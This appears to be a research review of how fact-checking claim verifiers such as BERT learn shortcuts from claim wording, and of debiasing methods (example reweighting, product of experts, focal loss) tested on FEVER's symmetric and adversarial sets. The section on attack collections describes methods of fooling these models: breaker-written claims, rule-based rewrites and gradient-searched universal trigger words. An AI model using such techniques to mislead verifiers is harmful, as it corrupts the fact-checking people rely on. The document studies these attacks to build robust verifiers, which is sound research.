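# Whether adversarial training and debiasing made claim verifiers robust

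## How claim verifiers learned shortcuts, and how robustness is tested

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge factual claims against written sources. A typical system searches a collection of documents, picks out sentences relevant to a claim, and passes them with the claim to a claim verifier, a model that labels the claim as supported, refuted, or not settled by the evidence. From 2019 on, researchers found that these models could get many labels right from the wording of the claim alone, and that reworded or specially built claims could fool them. Several groups then changed the training data or the training procedure to fix these weaknesses, which raised scores on the tests used at the time. Whether those higher scores show that verifiers became robust depends on what the tests measured.

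### The task and the FEVER dataset

Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, use the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The evidence is a Wikipedia sentence that names Peter Yates as the film's director and D'Antoni as its producer, so the right label is "refuted". If the claim named Yates instead, the same sentence would support it. A claim that the film lost money would be labelled "not enough information", because the sentence contains nothing about the film's finances. The label always depends on both the claim and the evidence, so a verifier that ignores the evidence has not done the task, even when its label is right.

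*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset behind most of this research, which holds 185,445 claims. The name stands for Fact Extraction and VERification. Annotators first received single sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short, single-fact claims. They then altered those claims by rephrasing or negating them, substituting a similar or dissimilar thing, or making them more specific or more general. The guidelines' examples for "Barack Obama toured the UK" include a negation (Obama has never been there), a similar substitute (Obama visited France) and a more specific version (a state visit to London). In a second stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence looked for evidence in Wikipedia, chose one of the three labels and recorded the sentences that justified it.

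The labels were mostly correct. The dataset's makers checked 227 examples themselves and found only four with the wrong label. The problem was how people had written the claims. An annotator who has to turn a true sentence into a false one will often just negate it, and the procedure did not require a comparable number of true negative claims. Negation words therefore became concentrated in the refuted claims. Thorne and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In trials, most annotators had trouble thinking of negations beyond adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to highlight alterations containing that word. Later counts suggest that the highlighting had a limited effect, since "did not" remained common and phrases such as "failed to" and "refused to" also predicted that a claim was refuted.

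FEVER's annotators recorded no evidence for claims labeled "not enough information", so anyone who trains a verifier on the dataset has to supply some. Thorne and colleagues tried using either a sentence from the most closely matching Wikipedia page or a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia. A random sentence is easy to spot as off-topic, which gives the model a second kind of shortcut.

### Cues in the claims

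Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, measured how accurately a model could classify claims from their wording alone. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model that was then among the strongest available, on FEVER claims with the evidence removed. The development set has 6,666 claims for each of the three labels, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%. The claim-only BERT scored 61.7%. NSMN, the leading system of the first FEVER competition, scored 69.7% with the evidence, only 8 points more. Decomposable attention, an older model that also used the evidence, scored 52.1%, lower than the claim-only BERT.

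A model can do well without evidence by using cues in a claim's wording or facts learned in pretraining. BERT's pretraining text, for example, included Wikipedia. To separate the two explanations, Schuster and colleagues trained an older sentence classifier, InferSent, on the claims alone. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones, which carry no knowledge of the world. Most of the advantage over the 33.3% baseline remained without outside knowledge, which suggests that wording was the main cause.

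To find the cues, the team ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information, a measure from the study of word co-occurrence. For a phrase *w* and a label *l* it is

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot \log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here *p(l | w)* is the share of the phrase's occurrences that fall in claims with label *l*, *p(l)* is the label's overall share, and *p(w,l)* is the frequency of phrase and label together. The logarithm is large when a phrase occurs with a label far more often than expected by chance. Ranking by the logarithm alone would put rare phrases at the top, because a phrase that occurs only once always has the same label. Multiplying by *p(w,l)* favours phrases that are both predictive and frequent, from which a model can gain most.

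"Did not" topped the list of cue phrases for refuted claims. In the training data, 83% of its occurrences were in refuted claims, although such claims make up only about a fifth of that data. In the development data, the share was 90%. "Yet to", "failed to" and "unable to" showed the same pattern, with shares of 88% to 90% in training and 95% or 96% in development. Ordinary testing missed the problem because the cues held in both sets, so a verifier that had learned them still scored well. The cues for the other two labels were weaker and less stable. "At least", for example, appeared in supported claims 72% of the time in training but only 48% in development. The team estimated that frequent cue phrases could reveal the label of about 34% of the refuted claims in the development set, 33% of the supported ones and 16% of those with too little information.

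Newer datasets have the problem too. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran a plain logistic regression on the word frequencies of claims, without evidence, on four datasets. They compared its macro-F1 (a score combining precision and recall, averaged across labels) with that of random labelling. The model scored 6.5 points higher on SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, 13.7 higher on AVeriTeC, which collects real-world claims, 15.0 higher on ClimateFEVER, and 26.7 higher on ClimateCheck, a set of social-media posts about the climate. The researchers treat gaps under about 5 points as annotation noise, so the effect is small on SciFact and large on ClimateCheck.

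Memorized facts matter more with large language models than they did with the models of 2019. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B, given FEVER claims without evidence, reached an accuracy of 0.828 after fine-tuning and 0.753 with no training on FEVER. The version without FEVER training could not have learned the dataset's cues from fine-tuning, so a good part of its score probably comes from facts it absorbed in pretraining. Removing the gold evidence is not a clean test of whether a model relies on memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) points out that other passages may repeat the deleted evidence, so a model that stays correct may have read those passages or remembered the answer.

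### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues wanted a test in which the claim alone would give no clue to the label. Their method turns one FEVER claim-evidence pair into four. In one example, the original evidence supports a claim about the actor Tim Roth. A person writes a new claim and a new evidence sentence that have the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact, so Roth is American in both. Pairing each claim with the other claim's evidence then reverses the label.

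| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | Original: Roth is an English actor and director | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | New: Roth is an American actor and director | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an English actor | New: Roth is an American actor and director | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | Original: Roth is an English actor and director | Refuted |

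Every claim now occurs twice, once with each label. A model that sees only the claim gives the same answer both times and is right only once, so its accuracy over complete groups of four is exactly 50%. Memorized facts, such as Roth being English, don't help, and neither do cue phrases such as "did not", because they also lead to the same answer both times. For example, one group contains the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers". The original evidence, that he played for them for 13 seasons, refutes the claim, while the invented evidence, that he played only for the Giants, supports it.

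The full set has 956 pairs, built from 99 supported and 140 refuted originals. It leaves out the label "not enough information", for which examples are easy to produce. Two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. The team considered the set too small for training and used it only for testing. Its small size also makes the test scores noisy.

Three verifiers trained on FEVER did badly on the newly generated pairs. The table shows their accuracy on these pairs and on the supported and refuted claims of the development set. ESIM is an older neural model for comparing two sentences.

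| Verifier | FEVER development set | Generated symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

BERT had the best score on ordinary claims and lost the most on the generated pairs, almost 28 points. The generated pairs share their vocabulary with the original dataset, and the team had drawn the originals from cases that NSMN labelled correctly, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot explain the drop. All three verifiers scored close to 50%, which is only a rough mark for guessing here because the scores cover only the generated pairs. The same paper proposed a first remedy, which gives more weight to training examples that go against the cues.

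### Two collections of attacks

The symmetric set targets one known weakness. Researchers often use it alongside two other test sets, which came from attempts to make verifiers fail by any method that worked.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report on a competition in three phases. "Builders" submitted verification systems, "breakers" each wrote up to 1,000 new claims to defeat them, and "fixers" tried to correct the weaknesses this exposed. Some breakers wrote their claims by hand, while one team generated them with the language model GPT-2 and had people label them. The attacks included claims that need facts from several pages and dates expressed indirectly, such as "4 years before 2005" for 2001. The organisers checked the claims against the task's guidelines. All eight systems scored lower on the attacks,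 and the one with the highest score on ordinary claims fell from 68.5% to 35.8%. These are FEVER scores, which count a supported or refuted claim as correct only if the system also found the right evidence, so a low score can reflect failures of search as well as verification. Later studies often remove the search step. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, keep only the supported and refuted FEVER 2.0 claims and give the model their gold evidence.

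As a baseline for the breakers, Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rules that rewrite common claim patterns. Some rules preserve the label. For example, one turns the false claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", which is also false. Others flip the label, producing claims such as "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is true even though it contains "not", a word associated with false claims in FEVER. Even these mechanical edits lowered existing systems' accuracy by between 11 and 29 points.

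The other collection uses universal triggers, single words that push a model towards a wrong label when added to almost any claim. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, searched for them using the model's gradients, which estimate how strongly each word would push the model towards the wrong label across many claims. This search kept finding words like "nothing" and "nobody", which really do make a true claim false, so the model's new label was often correct. To avoid this, the researchers added a second objective that favours words that preserve the meaning, and used GPT-2 to write whole sentences around the triggers. The trigger "during", for example, produced "Romani have moved to the Americas during the 19th century". The evidence supports this claim, but the verifier mislabelled it. The verifier's macro-F1 was 0.635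 on claims of this kind, against 0.866 on ordinary ones. The version that Schuster and colleagues used in 2021 has only 186 claims, and they warn of high variance. At that size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

### Three levels of test

If a team trains a verifier to rely less on phrases like "did not" and then scores it on the symmetric set, the test targets the same weakness the defence was built to fix. A gain shows that the method worked as intended and that the verifier's labels now depend less on the claim's wording, but it does not show what they depend on instead. A crude rule that answers "supported" whenever the nationality in the claim also appears in the evidence would get all four Tim Roth pairs right. A similar word-matching rule would fail on Bullitt, where the evidence that refutes the claim contains both D'Antoni's name and the phrase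 "directed by".

A team may also train on examples of an attack and test on fresh examples of the same attack. The organisers of FEVER 2.0 allowed for this by giving the fixers half of each breaker's claims and keeping the other half as a blind test. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, a 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues, used the idea to diagnose models of question answering and of inference between sentences. According to the summary in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a little training on challenge examples greatly improved accuracy on some attacks, such as those based on negation, and barely changed it on others, such as spelling errors. Quick improvement suggests that the original training data lacked such cases and that the model can learn them. But the model may have learned only surface features of the attack. If an attacker's template always produces false claims, the template becomes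 a new claim-only cue, and testing on fresh examples from the same template will not reveal the problem.

The hardest test uses a held-out attack, a type that was not used in training or in choosing settings such as how long to train. Of these tests, only success on this one supports calling a verifier robust to attacks its designers did not anticipate. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), models trained on one kind of numerical edit scored at least 96% on false claims made with that edit, but every one of them collapsed on at least one other kind.

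Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, found a more extreme shortcut, this time in the evidence. They trained a verifier on scientific claims, using a fixed placeholder in place of evidence for every claim labelled "not enough information". On new claims with the same placeholder, its F1 for that label was perfect. When the placeholder was replaced with a related passage that didn't settle the claim, its F1 was zero. The verifier recognised none of 54 such cases that people had checked by hand, and mostly answered "supported".

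Held-out results can be misread. A verifier that fails on a disguised date may be unable to do the subtraction, rather than relying on a shortcut. If every held-out edit turns a true claim false, a verifier that labels anything unusual "refuted" will pass, and only edits that preserve the label will catch it. The attack score also needs to be reported with a score on ordinary claims, because in Liu and colleagues' experiments some models improved on the challenge examples but got worse at the original task.

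## Reweighting training examples by the phrases in their claims

To stop a verifier from learning that "did not" means "refuted", Schuster and colleagues kept the FEVER training data but changed how much each example counts. A few supported claims contain "did not", and if those claims count for more, a model gains less by linking the phrase to a single label. Training on symmetric data, where every claim appears with both labels, could also prevent this, but they judged that a large enough set would cost too much to write.

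### Calculating the weights

Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses on all examples, counting each example once. The loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label. In the reweighted version, example *i* counts 1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾ times, where the extra weight α⁽ⁱ⁾ is zero or positive. The team calculated these extra weights before training, using only the claims and their labels.

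The calculation starts from the bias of each n-gram (a run of *n* consecutive words) towards each label. For the n-gram *w_j* and the label *c*, the bias is

$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_{i\in S_j,\;y^{(i)}=c}(1+\alpha^{(i)})}{\sum_{i\in S_j}(1+\alpha^{(i)})}$$

Here *S_j* is the set of training claims that contain the phrase, and *y*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the label of claim *i*. The denominator is the total weight of the claims in *S_j*, and the numerator is the total weight of those with label *c*. When all the extra weights are zero, the bias of "did not" towards "refuted" is 0.83, the share of claims containing "did not" that are labelled "refuted" in the raw training data.

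The team then looked for the extra weights that solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\max_{c}\,(b_j^c)+\lambda\lVert\vec{\alpha}\rVert_2\right)$$

where *V* is the set of n-grams in the claims. For each phrase, only the largest of its three biases enters the sum. The three always add up to 1, so the largest cannot fall below one third, and it reaches one third only when the phrase is equally common, by weight, under all three labels. The second term is a penalty that grows with the extra weights, and the constant λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the calculation could choose enormous weights for tiny improvements in balance.

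With the weights fixed, the verifier trains on the reweighted loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1+\alpha^{(i)})\,L(x^{(i)},y^{(i)})$$

The weights depend only on the training data, so the same weights work with any model. The formulas do not include local mutual information, which the team used to find and rank the cue phrases. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as giving less weight to biased claims. No claim's weight falls below 1, but some claims' weights rise, so a typical "did not" claim counts for less relative to those claims.

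### A worked example

Suppose that 100 training claims contain "did not", of which 83 are labeled refuted, 10 supported and 7 "not enough information". These numbers are very close to the real shares of 83%, 11% and 6% given in slides by Schuster and colleagues. If each refuted claim keeps a weight of 1, the refuted group's total weight is 83, and the other two groups must each reach the same total.

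| Label | Claims | Weight of each claim | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 83 | 1 | 83 |
| Supported | 10 | 83 / 10 = 8.3 | 83 |
| Not enough information | 7 | 83 / 7 ≈ 11.9 | 83 |

The phrase is no longer associated with any one label more than the others, but 17 claims now carry two thirds of its weight. A common formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 35. The 100 weighted claims therefore hold roughly as much statistical information as 35 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also magnifies mistakes and coincidences. One wrong label among the seven unsettled claims has as much effect as twelve among the refuted ones, and if several of the seven happen to be about the same film, its title may become a new cue.

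The real weights differ from these for two reasons. First, the penalty can keep the calculation from reaching perfect balance. Second, a claim can contain several phrases but has only one weight. For example, raising the weight of a supported claim that contains both "did not" and "United States" improves the balance for "did not" but worsens it for "United States", which already has 64% of its occurrences in supported claims.

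Even so, the weights came close to balancing the three labels. Among claims containing "did not", the refuted share fell from 83% to 35%, with 29% labelled "supported" and 36% "not enough information". The refuted share ended between 30% and 35% for all ten of the top cue phrases for refuted claims. The shares before and after imply that supported claims with "did not" received, on average, about 6 times the weight of refuted ones, and "not enough information" claims about 14 times. Only 2% of claims containing "at least one" were refuted, and raising that share to 26% required giving the refuted claims an average weight roughly 30 times that of the supported ones.

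### Gains and losses in accuracy

In the original experiment, reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the generated symmetric pairs by 3.3 points (58.3% to 61.6%) and lowered its accuracy on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims by 1.6 points (86.2% to 84.6%). ESIM gained 3.4 points on the symmetric pairs (55.9% to 59.3%) and lost 4.8 on ordinary claims (80.8% to 76.0%). Some loss is to be expected because the cues also hold in the development set, so a verifier that uses them less misses some easy correct answers.

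With reweighting, BERT classified about 24 more of the 717 generated pairs correctly. It still scored 23 points lower on them than on ordinary claims, even though the weights had spread the main cue phrases almost evenly over the labels. Those phrases can therefore explain only part of the original drop, unless BERT kept using them despite the reweighting.

Later runs confirm a gain on the symmetric pairs but differ on whether reweighting lowers accuracy on ordinary claims. Schuster, Shah and colleagues give averages over five training runs with a newer version of the software in the notes to their published code, and these show no loss for BERT on ordinary claims. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, reran the method to compare it with their own and found a small loss. They also tested it on an adversarial set of claims designed to cause errors in FEVER-trained models. Xu and colleagues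 did the same with verifiers that chose between only two labels, "supported" and "refuted". The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after reweighting.

| Experiment | Symmetric pairs | FEVER development set | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, original paper | 58.3% → 61.6% | 86.2% → 84.6% | not tested |
| Schuster and colleagues, five later runs | 57.5% → 61.6% | 85.9% → 86.0% | not tested |
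| Lee and colleagues, five runs | 58.8% → 61.9% | 86.2% → 85.6% | 49.7% → 49.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, two labels, five runs | 72.1% → 73.4% | not reported | 61.9% → 64.5% |

The adversarial set is the more demanding test because nobody designed the weights for its attacks. Lee and colleagues found practically no change on it, while Xu and colleagues found a gain of 2.6 points, with scores that varied by about 1.4 points from run to run. Reweighting may help a little against such attacks, but the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues' results were more encouraging on Fool Me Twice, a separate dataset of claims that crowd-workers produced in a game. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 40.8% to 43.8%.

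With only two labels, the unweighted BERT scored about 14 points higher on the symmetric test's generated pairs than it had with three, and reweighting added only 1.3 points. Some of the errors in the original experiment probably came from the verifier answering "not enough information", which is never correct on this test, rather than from following a cue to the opposite label.

Later work still cites the original figure. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) lists a 3.3-point gain for BERT on the symmetric claims among the results of debiasing methods. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) credits Schuster and colleagues with a symmetric score of 57.46%, but that is the unweighted baseline from their code notes.

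### Phrases that weights cannot balance

Reweighting needs counterexamples, because if every claim with a certain phrase has the same label, the phrase's largest bias stays at 1 whatever the weights. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports such phrases in SNLI, a dataset for the related task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always with the label "contradiction".

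To fix this, that study created the missing counterexamples. A language model slightly changed the first sentence of a pair so that the second, with its cue phrase intact, received a different label. That model and a second one checked the results. The classifier was then trained on a mix of the new pairs, their originals and fresh samples of the old data. The share of test pairs on which it labelled both versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the gain shows that the classifier had overcome this particular weakness.

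The group that proposed reweighting had already tried something similar on FEVER. In *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification*, Shah, Schuster and Barzilay (2019) took 41,850 refuted claim-evidence pairs and automatically rewrote the evidence to agree with the claim. One model deleted the words that contradicted the claim, and another filled the gaps to match it. The same claims, including their negations, then also appeared with the label "supported". BERT's accuracy on the test half of a later symmetric set rose from 66.1% to 67.8%, a gain of about 9 of 534 pairs. Adding new examples therefore doesn't guarantee a large improvement either.

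Cues can also lie in combinations of words. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious, which is a reason to balance all words, not only suspicious ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply with a toy dataset of phrases like those in film reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the single words are balanced, but a model can still memorise the two-word phrases and fail on "not very good".

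Schuster and colleagues' method covers phrases as well as single words, but the difficulty returns with longer phrases and with words that are not adjacent in the claim. Longer phrases appear in fewer claims, so those claims are more likely to all have the same label. Schwartz and Stanovsky also warn that balancing every combination of features would leave nothing to learn. That objection applies less to a claim verifier if the balancing covers only the claims, because the relation between claim and evidence still determines the label, as it does in the symmetric test set.

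Even where counterexamples exist, their weights may lose their effect during training, because a large network can eventually fit every training example and does not have to get some wrong to get others right. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after enough passes over the data most of the weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, whereas Schuster and colleagues weighted individual examples, but the same explanation would apply to both. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT for only three passes, and longer training might have reduced their gain.

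### Cues in the evidence and errors of reasoning

Weights calculated from claims cannot reflect the evidence. Qiu and colleagues kept the claims the same and varied only the passages paired with the label "not enough information" in training. Weights based on the claims would have been nearly the same for each version of the training data, but the resulting verifiers performed differently. Among hand-checked cases that the verifier trained with placeholders had missed, the one trained with unrelated passages recognised 21.6%, and the one trained with closely matching passages from a keyword search recognised 69.1%.

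Other cues lie in how many words a claim shares with its evidence. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap in FEVER as the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two texts combined. The average was 0.19 for supported claims and 0.15 for the rest. The difference is modest, but a model can use it, and a list of phrases from the claims won't reveal it. The paper also found one of six common negation words in 16.4% of refuted claims and 1.2% of the others. Most refuted claims contain none of these words, so a verifier needs another basis for most of its "refuted" labels, whether or not it ignores them.

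A verifier should base its verdicts on reasoning about the evidence, which reweighting does not teach directly. Reweighting changes how much each existing example counts in training, but it adds no new kinds of problem. A verifier that cannot work out that "4 years before 2005" means 2001 will still fail on that claim, even after reweighting balances every phrase in the training data. Xu and colleagues' debiasing method scored higher than reweighting on all three of their main tests, but they found that errors remained on claims that required calculation or facts from several pieces of evidence.

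## Training against a model that sees only the claim

Reweighting works from short phrases, so it can miss other cues in a claim. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, instead trained a second, small model to predict the label from the claim alone, and used its predictions to change what the verifier learns. This bias-only model learns the cues itself, so nobody has to list them. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, scored 79.1% on FEVER from the claims alone when the only labels were "supported" and "refuted".

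Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed nearly the same idea at the same time. Both groups train the bias-only model, freeze it, and then train the main model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the two models together, which is more convenient, and theirs was the only one of the three studies to use FEVER.

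### The product of experts

In the FEVER experiments the verifier is BERT, which reads the claim and the evidence together. The bias-only model is a branch added for training, a small network with three hidden layers that receives only the claim. Verifier and branch each give a probability to every label. Training multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

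$$p_C(k)=\frac{p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}{\sum_{j}p_B(j)\,p_M(j)}$$

Here *p_B(k)* is the branch's probability for label *k*, *p_M(k)* is the verifier's, and *p_C(k)* is the combined probability. The name "product of experts" comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who had proposed multiplying the predictions of specialised models nearly two decades earlier.

For an example with the correct label *y*, the loss is −log *p_C(y)*, which updates only the verifier. The branch learns from its own loss, −log *p_B(y)*, which must not update any component that the branch shares with the verifier. Otherwise, the verifier would learn the cues it is meant to avoid.

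Suppose a claim contains "did not", and the claim-only branch gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The untrained verifier gives each label one third, so the combined probabilities equal the branch's. If the correct label is "refuted", the loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.105, compared with 1.099 without the branch. If the correct label is "supported", the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The verifier can therefore reduce the loss far more on exceptions like this than on typical "did not" claims, where little loss remains.

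The gradient, which determines how each example changes the verifier, shows the same thing in more detail. For one example it is

$$\nabla_{\theta}L=-\sum_{k}\bigl(\delta_{yk}-p_C(k)\bigr)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log p_M(k)$$

where θ stands for the verifier's parameters and δ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same formula with *p_M(k)* in place of *p_C(k)*. The bracket gives the strength and direction of the push on each label's score. For the refuted claim, the upward push on "refuted" is 0.10 instead of 0.67. For the supported claim, the upward push on "supported" is 0.95 instead of 0.67, and the downward push on "refuted" is 0.90 instead of 0.33. When the branch is certain and correct, the example has no effect at all. When the branch gives all labels the same probability, training proceeds as usual.

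These pushes balance out if the branch's probabilities match the data. Out of 100 such claims, 90 are refuted and push the "refuted" score up by 0.10 each, a total of 9. The other 10 push it down by 0.90 each, also a total of 9. The phrase by itself does not push the verifier toward any label, so the verifier must use the evidence to tell the 90 from the 10. Under ordinary training, the same claims would push the score up by 60 in total and down by about 3.

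He et al. reach a similar conclusion by splitting the loss into parts. Apart from a constant, it equals the ordinary loss plus log Σ *p_B(k)p_M(k)*, a penalty that grows as the verifier puts its probability on the same labels as the bias-only model. Ordinary training rewards a correct answer however the verifier reached it. The penalty reduces that reward when the answer merely repeats the bias-only model's prediction.

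### Debiased focal loss

The second method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues uses the branch only to decide how much each example counts:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-p_B(y_i)\bigr)^{\gamma}\,\log p_M(y_i)$$

The original focal loss, from research on detecting objects in images, gives less weight to examples that a classifier already gets right. The debiased version gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right. An exponent γ of 0 restores ordinary training, and larger values reduce the weight of the biased examples further. The team used 2 for FEVER without tuning it. The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign that Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) include in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*.

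The table compares the methods on the two "did not" claims, again with a verifier that gives each label one third.

| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Product-of-experts loss | Focal weight (γ = 2) | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 1.099 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Supported | 1.099 | 2.996 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The focal loss never gives an exception more weight than ordinary training does. It almost removes the typical claims, and with an exponent of 2 it can overcorrect. Among the same 100 claims, the 90 refuted ones have a total weight of 0.9 and the other 10 a total weight of about 9, so a verifier that looked only at the phrase would learn that "did not" is a sign that the claim is *not* refuted. With an exponent of 1, the two groups would have nearly equal weight, 9 and 9.5.

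The focal weight also depends only on the branch's probability for the correct label, while the product of experts uses every label's probability. This difference mattered in an experiment by Clark and colleagues. They added an artificial token to MNLI, a dataset like SNLI with more varied text, so that the token ruled out one of the three labels but did not distinguish the other two. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example. Weighting examples by one minus that probability, which is the debiased focal loss with an exponent of 1, therefore gave them nearly equal weights. On test data where the token was random, ordinary training scored 68.1%, weighting 70.4% and the product of experts 77.3%. A model trained without the misleading token scored 78.9%.

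The name "product of experts" is sometimes also used for weighting. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses it for a scheme that downweights every example on which the bias-only model is confident, including those it gets wrong. Those exceptions are the most useful examples for training a verifier.

### Why the branch is dropped after training

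The combined prediction is as biased as the training data. For a "did not" claim, it starts from 0.90 for "refuted", and the evidence has to overcome that. This is useful during training because the verifier has to learn only what can't be predicted from the claim alone. On new claims, where the phrase may no longer predict the label, the bias-only model would bring back the old errors, so all three groups discard it after training and use the main model alone.

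Clark and colleagues justify the method with probability theory. If the cue and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known, the correct probability of a label is proportional to its probability given the cue times its probability given the rest of the example, divided by its overall frequency. The bias-only model estimates the probability given the cue, so the main model should learn the remaining factors.

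In practice the formula leaves out the division by frequency. Clark and colleagues defend this for their own datasets, partly because the labels in MNLI are equally common. But only about a fifth of the claims in FEVER's training data are refuted, so the claim-only branch also learns how common each label is, and the verifier learns as if all labels were equally common. Some of the gain on the symmetric test set, where supported and refuted pairs are balanced, may come from this rather than from the verifier ignoring phrases in the claim.

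The independence assumption can also fail. In another artificial test by Clark and colleagues, a token at the start of each sentence usually indicated the label, and a token at the end showed whether the first one was reliable. The bias-only model read only the first token. When that token was random, the label it indicated should have received a probability of about 33%, but the main model gave it 22.5%. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's expected mistakes, and it kept doing so after that model was removed. The same could happen on FEVER if something in the evidence shows when a claim's wording is misleading.

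To prevent this, Clark and colleagues let the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only prediction for each example. Accuracy in that test rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. But on other datasets, the model learned to set this weight close to zero and picked up the bias again. They added a penalty to discourage this, but chose its size using the test set, which they acknowledge as a weakness of those results.

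### Results on FEVER

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training, Schuster and colleagues' reweighting, and RUBi. RUBi is a method from visual question answering that scales down the verifier's scores according to the bias-only model's predictions.

| Training method | FEVER development set | Generated symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.99% | 56.49% |
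| RUBi | 86.23% | 57.60% |
| Reweighting | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.07% | 64.02% |
| Product of experts | 86.46% | 66.25% |

The verifier correctly classified 405 of the 717 generated pairs after ordinary training, 459 with the focal loss and 475 with the product of experts. The product of experts gained 9.8 points, nearly twice as much as reweighting, without losing accuracy on ordinary claims. The focal loss gained 7.5 points but lost 2.9 on ordinary claims, perhaps because its weights overcorrected for the cues.

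All the percentages from the team's own FEVER runs on the symmetric pairs correspond to whole numbers of pairs, which suggests that each comes from a single run. When Mendelson and Belinkov repeated the experiment with five runs per method, accuracy rose from 56.0% with ordinary training to 61.9% with the product of experts and 62.1% with the focal loss. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, found a similar gain for a product of experts whose bias-only model was a small language model rather than a claim-only branch, but they also found a 4.8-point drop in accuracy on ordinary claims.

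Some loss of accuracy is likely because the verifier learns less from every example that the claim-only branch predicts well. A refuted "did not" claim may come with evidence that contradicts it, and the verifier could learn from that evidence, but the branch has made the training loss small. Clark and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the effective amount of training data. He, Zha and Wang found that their debiased models learned more slowly, and they trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four.

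Weaker models can lose much more accuracy on the full test set. On SNLI, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained InferSent, the older sentence classifier, and tested it on a "hard" subset from which an earlier team had removed every example that a model could solve from the second sentence alone. The focal loss raised InferSent's accuracy on this subset from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered its accuracy on the full test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard subset and lost 1.0 on the full set.

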